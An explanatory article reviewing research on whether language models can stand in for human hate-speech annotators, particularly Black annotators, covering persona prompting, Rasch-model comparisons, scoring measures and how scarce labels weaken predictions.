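A language model can label text without training on a particular set of annotators, and it costs much less than human labelling. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, six people labelled 5,000 German TikTok comments for $416, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 for $28. Classifiers trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels matched the human majority better than classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels did.

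That result doesn't measure how well the model predicts missing perspectives, because the test labels came from the same six annotators, none of them Black. A model can reproduce a panel's majority very well and still miss the views of groups that weren't on the panel. Language models' labels can also be biased against African American English.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared language models with the Berkeley corpus's annotators. They used a Rasch model, the kind of statistical model that Sachdeva and colleagues fitted to the corpus in 2022. It separates the hatefulness of a comment and the difficulty of a question from the severity of the rater, meaning their reluctance to choose answers that indicate hate. They fixed the comment and question values at those estimated from human ratings, then estimated the severity of nine language models, including Claude Opus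 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

All nine models gave hateful ratings more readily than the median human. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to be closer to the human median, with a correlation of 0.52 between capability and severity (reluctance to give hateful ratings). Reversing the order of the questions made most of the nine more reluctant to give hateful ratings, though the change was significant only for the four least capable.

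The researchers also estimated whether each model's severity changed with the group a comment targeted. For comments about Black people, the less capable models gave hateful ratings more readily than their general severity would predict, and the more capable ones generally did so less readily. Like the less capable models, Black annotators in the 2022 study leaned towards more hateful ratings of these comments. However, the 2026 comparison doesn't show whether those models matched Black annotators, because it doesn't separate human raters by race and takes its human standard from a mostly white pool.

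The corpus has 70 comments with more than 200 annotations each. For a better comparison, researchers could check the models' ratings of these comments against those of the Black annotators who judged them.

### Asking a model to answer as a Black annotator

The simplest way to get a missing perspective from a model is to describe the annotator in the prompt. For each of the 136,000 labels in the Berkeley corpus, Giorgi and colleagues gave a language model the annotator's recorded age, race, gender, politics and other traits, and had it label the same post. This produced a synthetic copy of the dataset.

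The personas made little difference. The researchers compared 1,950 combinations of an annotator trait and a target group, such as Black annotators and posts about women. Human annotators with and without the trait differed significantly in 46 percent of the combinations, while the personas differed significantly in 3.3 percent. In the 36 combinations where both differed, the direction and strength of the simulated difference were almost unrelated to those of the human one (a correlation of −0.105). A persona could therefore make a model stricter where the real group was more lenient.

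This was a check against real hate-speech labels, including some from Black annotators, but the correlation covers all traits together, with no separate figure for race. The four models were also small, with at most about 11 billion parameters, and much less capable than those available in late 2026.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) provides the clearest comparison with Black annotators, though for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy instead of hate speech. The 23 models tested have downloadable weights and between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Twelve are instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests, as chatbots do), and 11 are base models, which only continue text.

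They compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings a group had actually given. The score is

s = 1 − (distance between the two distributions) / 4

where the distance is how much probability would have to move, multiplied by how many steps it would have to move. Suppose half of a comment's Black annotators rate it 3 and half rate it 4, while the model is certain of 4. Half of the probability has to move one step, so the distance is 0.5 and the score is 0.875. A perfect match scores 1.

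Without a demographic profile in the prompt, all the instruction-tuned models gave ratings closer to those of white annotators than to those of Black annotators across the three tasks combined. Telling the models to answer as a Black person worsened the match with Black annotators. On offensiveness, the match score fell by 0.074 on average, as if 30 percent of the model's probability had moved one step further from the real ratings. For profiles of Black women, it fell by 0.087. The match still worsened when the researchers rewrote the prompt as an interview in which the model stated its identity.

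Occhipinti and colleagues attribute this to stereotyping. Black annotators rated comments about 0.2 points more offensive than the average annotator on the five-point scale, and the Black profile raised the models' ratings by about 0.3 points. But an overshoot of 0.1 points can't by itself explain the worse match. A model that started at the overall average would have gone from 0.2 points too low to 0.1 too high, which is an improvement. Many models must have already rated comments too high, or the profile must have distorted how they spread their answers across the scale. The researchers did find that the more a profile raised models' ratings, the more alignment they lost, whichever group the profile named.

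Base models, by contrast, moved slightly closer to every group, including Black annotators, when given profiles. But they gained only 0.014, and the instruction-tuned models had started 0.077 ahead on average, so the base models were still not the better choice.

The offensiveness ratings come from POPQUORN, which had about 32 Black annotators and eight ratings per comment. Each comment had about one Black annotator on average, so the distribution of Black opinion that a model had to match was often a single person's rating. The researchers confirmed their main results with other measures that are less affected by this problem, but the finding is still based on about 32 people's ratings of one set of Reddit comments.

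### Better for averages than for individuals

Race predicts an individual's rating poorly but can still shift a group's average, so demographic prompts may be more useful for estimating averages. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, this is the central claim. The researchers tested models on three datasets of offensiveness and chatbot safety. The expected squared error in predicting the average answer of n people is

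(squared error in the predicted average) + σ² / n

where σ² is the variation between individuals that demographics don't explain. If 40 percent of people answer "yes", σ² is about 0.24. A profile that reduces the first term by 0.01 is almost invisible when predicting one person, because 0.24 of unavoidable error remains. With 81 people, the unavoidable part is 0.003, and the same improvement stands out.

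The results fit this pattern. Profiles hardly changed accuracy for individuals (58.7 percent without them, at most 58.9 percent with them), but they reduced the squared error for the whole pool's average from 0.191 to about 0.13. For averages within a demographic group, which matter more here, the error fell from 0.263 to 0.230–0.235. No single trait, such as race or age, explained more than 6.2 percent of the disagreement about the same text.

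Some of this gain may be unrelated to demographics. Without profiles, the model receives the same prompt for every annotator of a comment and should give the same yes-or-no answer each time, so its predicted share is either 0 or 100 percent. If 40 percent of annotators find the comment offensive, answering "no" for everyone gives a squared error of 0.16. If irrelevant details in the profiles made the model answer "yes" for a random 20 percent, the error would fall to 0.04, even though the profiles contained no information about anyone's views. When the researchers instead asked the model for the share directly, the error fell only from 0.067 to about 0.06 for a single answer. Repeating the test with profiles shuffled among annotators would show how much of the gain depends on matching each annotator with the right profile.

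These results average over all groups, so they don't show whether predictions for Black annotators improved. They also don't contradict Occhipinti and colleagues, because predictions can improve overall while getting worse for one group. The prompts also differed. Models that had to write out how a group might read a particular post usually did better than models that only received a profile.

### Why scarcity weakens the prediction

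The fewer labels from Black annotators a dataset contains, the greater the need to predict the missing ones, but the less training data there is for any model that learns from those labels.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 posts with three annotations each, and 1 percent of the posts contain a certain kind of coded insult. That gives 300 annotations of such posts. As before, 70 percent of Black annotators and 40 percent of others would call them hateful. A cautious model doesn't rely entirely on a few judgements. It mixes them with what everyone else thinks, and a simple version of this is

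prediction = (n × Black annotators' share + 20 × others' share) / (n + 20)

where n is the number of judgements by Black annotators, and the model treats the other annotators' opinion as worth 20 more. Neural networks don't use this exact formula, but they too tend to fall back on the general pattern when they have few examples of an exception.

| Black share of annotations | Black annotators' judgements of such posts | Margin of error for their share | Model's average prediction of their share |
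|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 7 points | 66% |
| 13% | 39 | 14 points | 60% |
| 7% | 21 | 20 points | 55% |
| 1% | 3 | about 50 points | 44% |

In the last row, the model wrongly predicts that most Black annotators would not call the posts hateful. The error is hard to notice because it looks like agreement between the groups. Someone using the model to look for hidden disagreement would conclude that there wasn't any.

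Having few labels from a group makes its judgements harder to predict and the predictions harder to check. Zhang and Çöltekin warn against trusting their own scores for very small groups. For example, non-binary annotators supplied only 64 of the hate-speech labels in their test, and those posts might have been easy ones. Zhang and Çöltekin recommend having all annotators judge a shared set of disputed posts.

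Wang, Zhang and colleagues came close to directly testing how well a model predicts the ratings of groups missing from its training data. They trained a model on offensiveness ratings from many countries but left out one group for each trait, such as Brazilians and people over 50. The squared error for group averages was 0.255 for groups in the training data and 0.310 for those left out, although accuracy for individuals was about the same. The groups left out might have been harder to predict even if they had been included, and race wasn't among the traits. Repeating the experiment on Kumar's data while removing more and more of its roughly 2,100 Black annotators would show how quickly predictions for them get worse.

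Those annotators' judgements could also help with datasets that have few or no Black annotators. Researchers could train a model on Kumar's data or the Berkeley corpus and use it to predict how Black annotators would judge Davidson's tweets, for example. This assumes that what the model learned carries over to other posts and definitions. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on others, including demographics again reduced the error in predicting averages but not individual judgements.

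Language models don't remove the need for Black annotators. They can produce judgements without annotators because they learn from a vast amount of text, some of it by Black writers, but the results for Black profiles show that these judgements need checking. The check requires labels from Black annotators, which are scarce, and without them a project can't tell whether a model is simulating those annotators well or reproducing a stereotype.

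Predictions are safer when used to decide where real judgements are needed. Having five Black annotators judge every HateXplain post would take about 100,000 judgements. If they judged only the tenth of posts on which a model predicted that Black annotators would disagree with the majority label, that would fall to about 10,000, and they would see much less abuse. They would also need to judge a random sample of the remaining posts to find disagreements the model had failed to predict.
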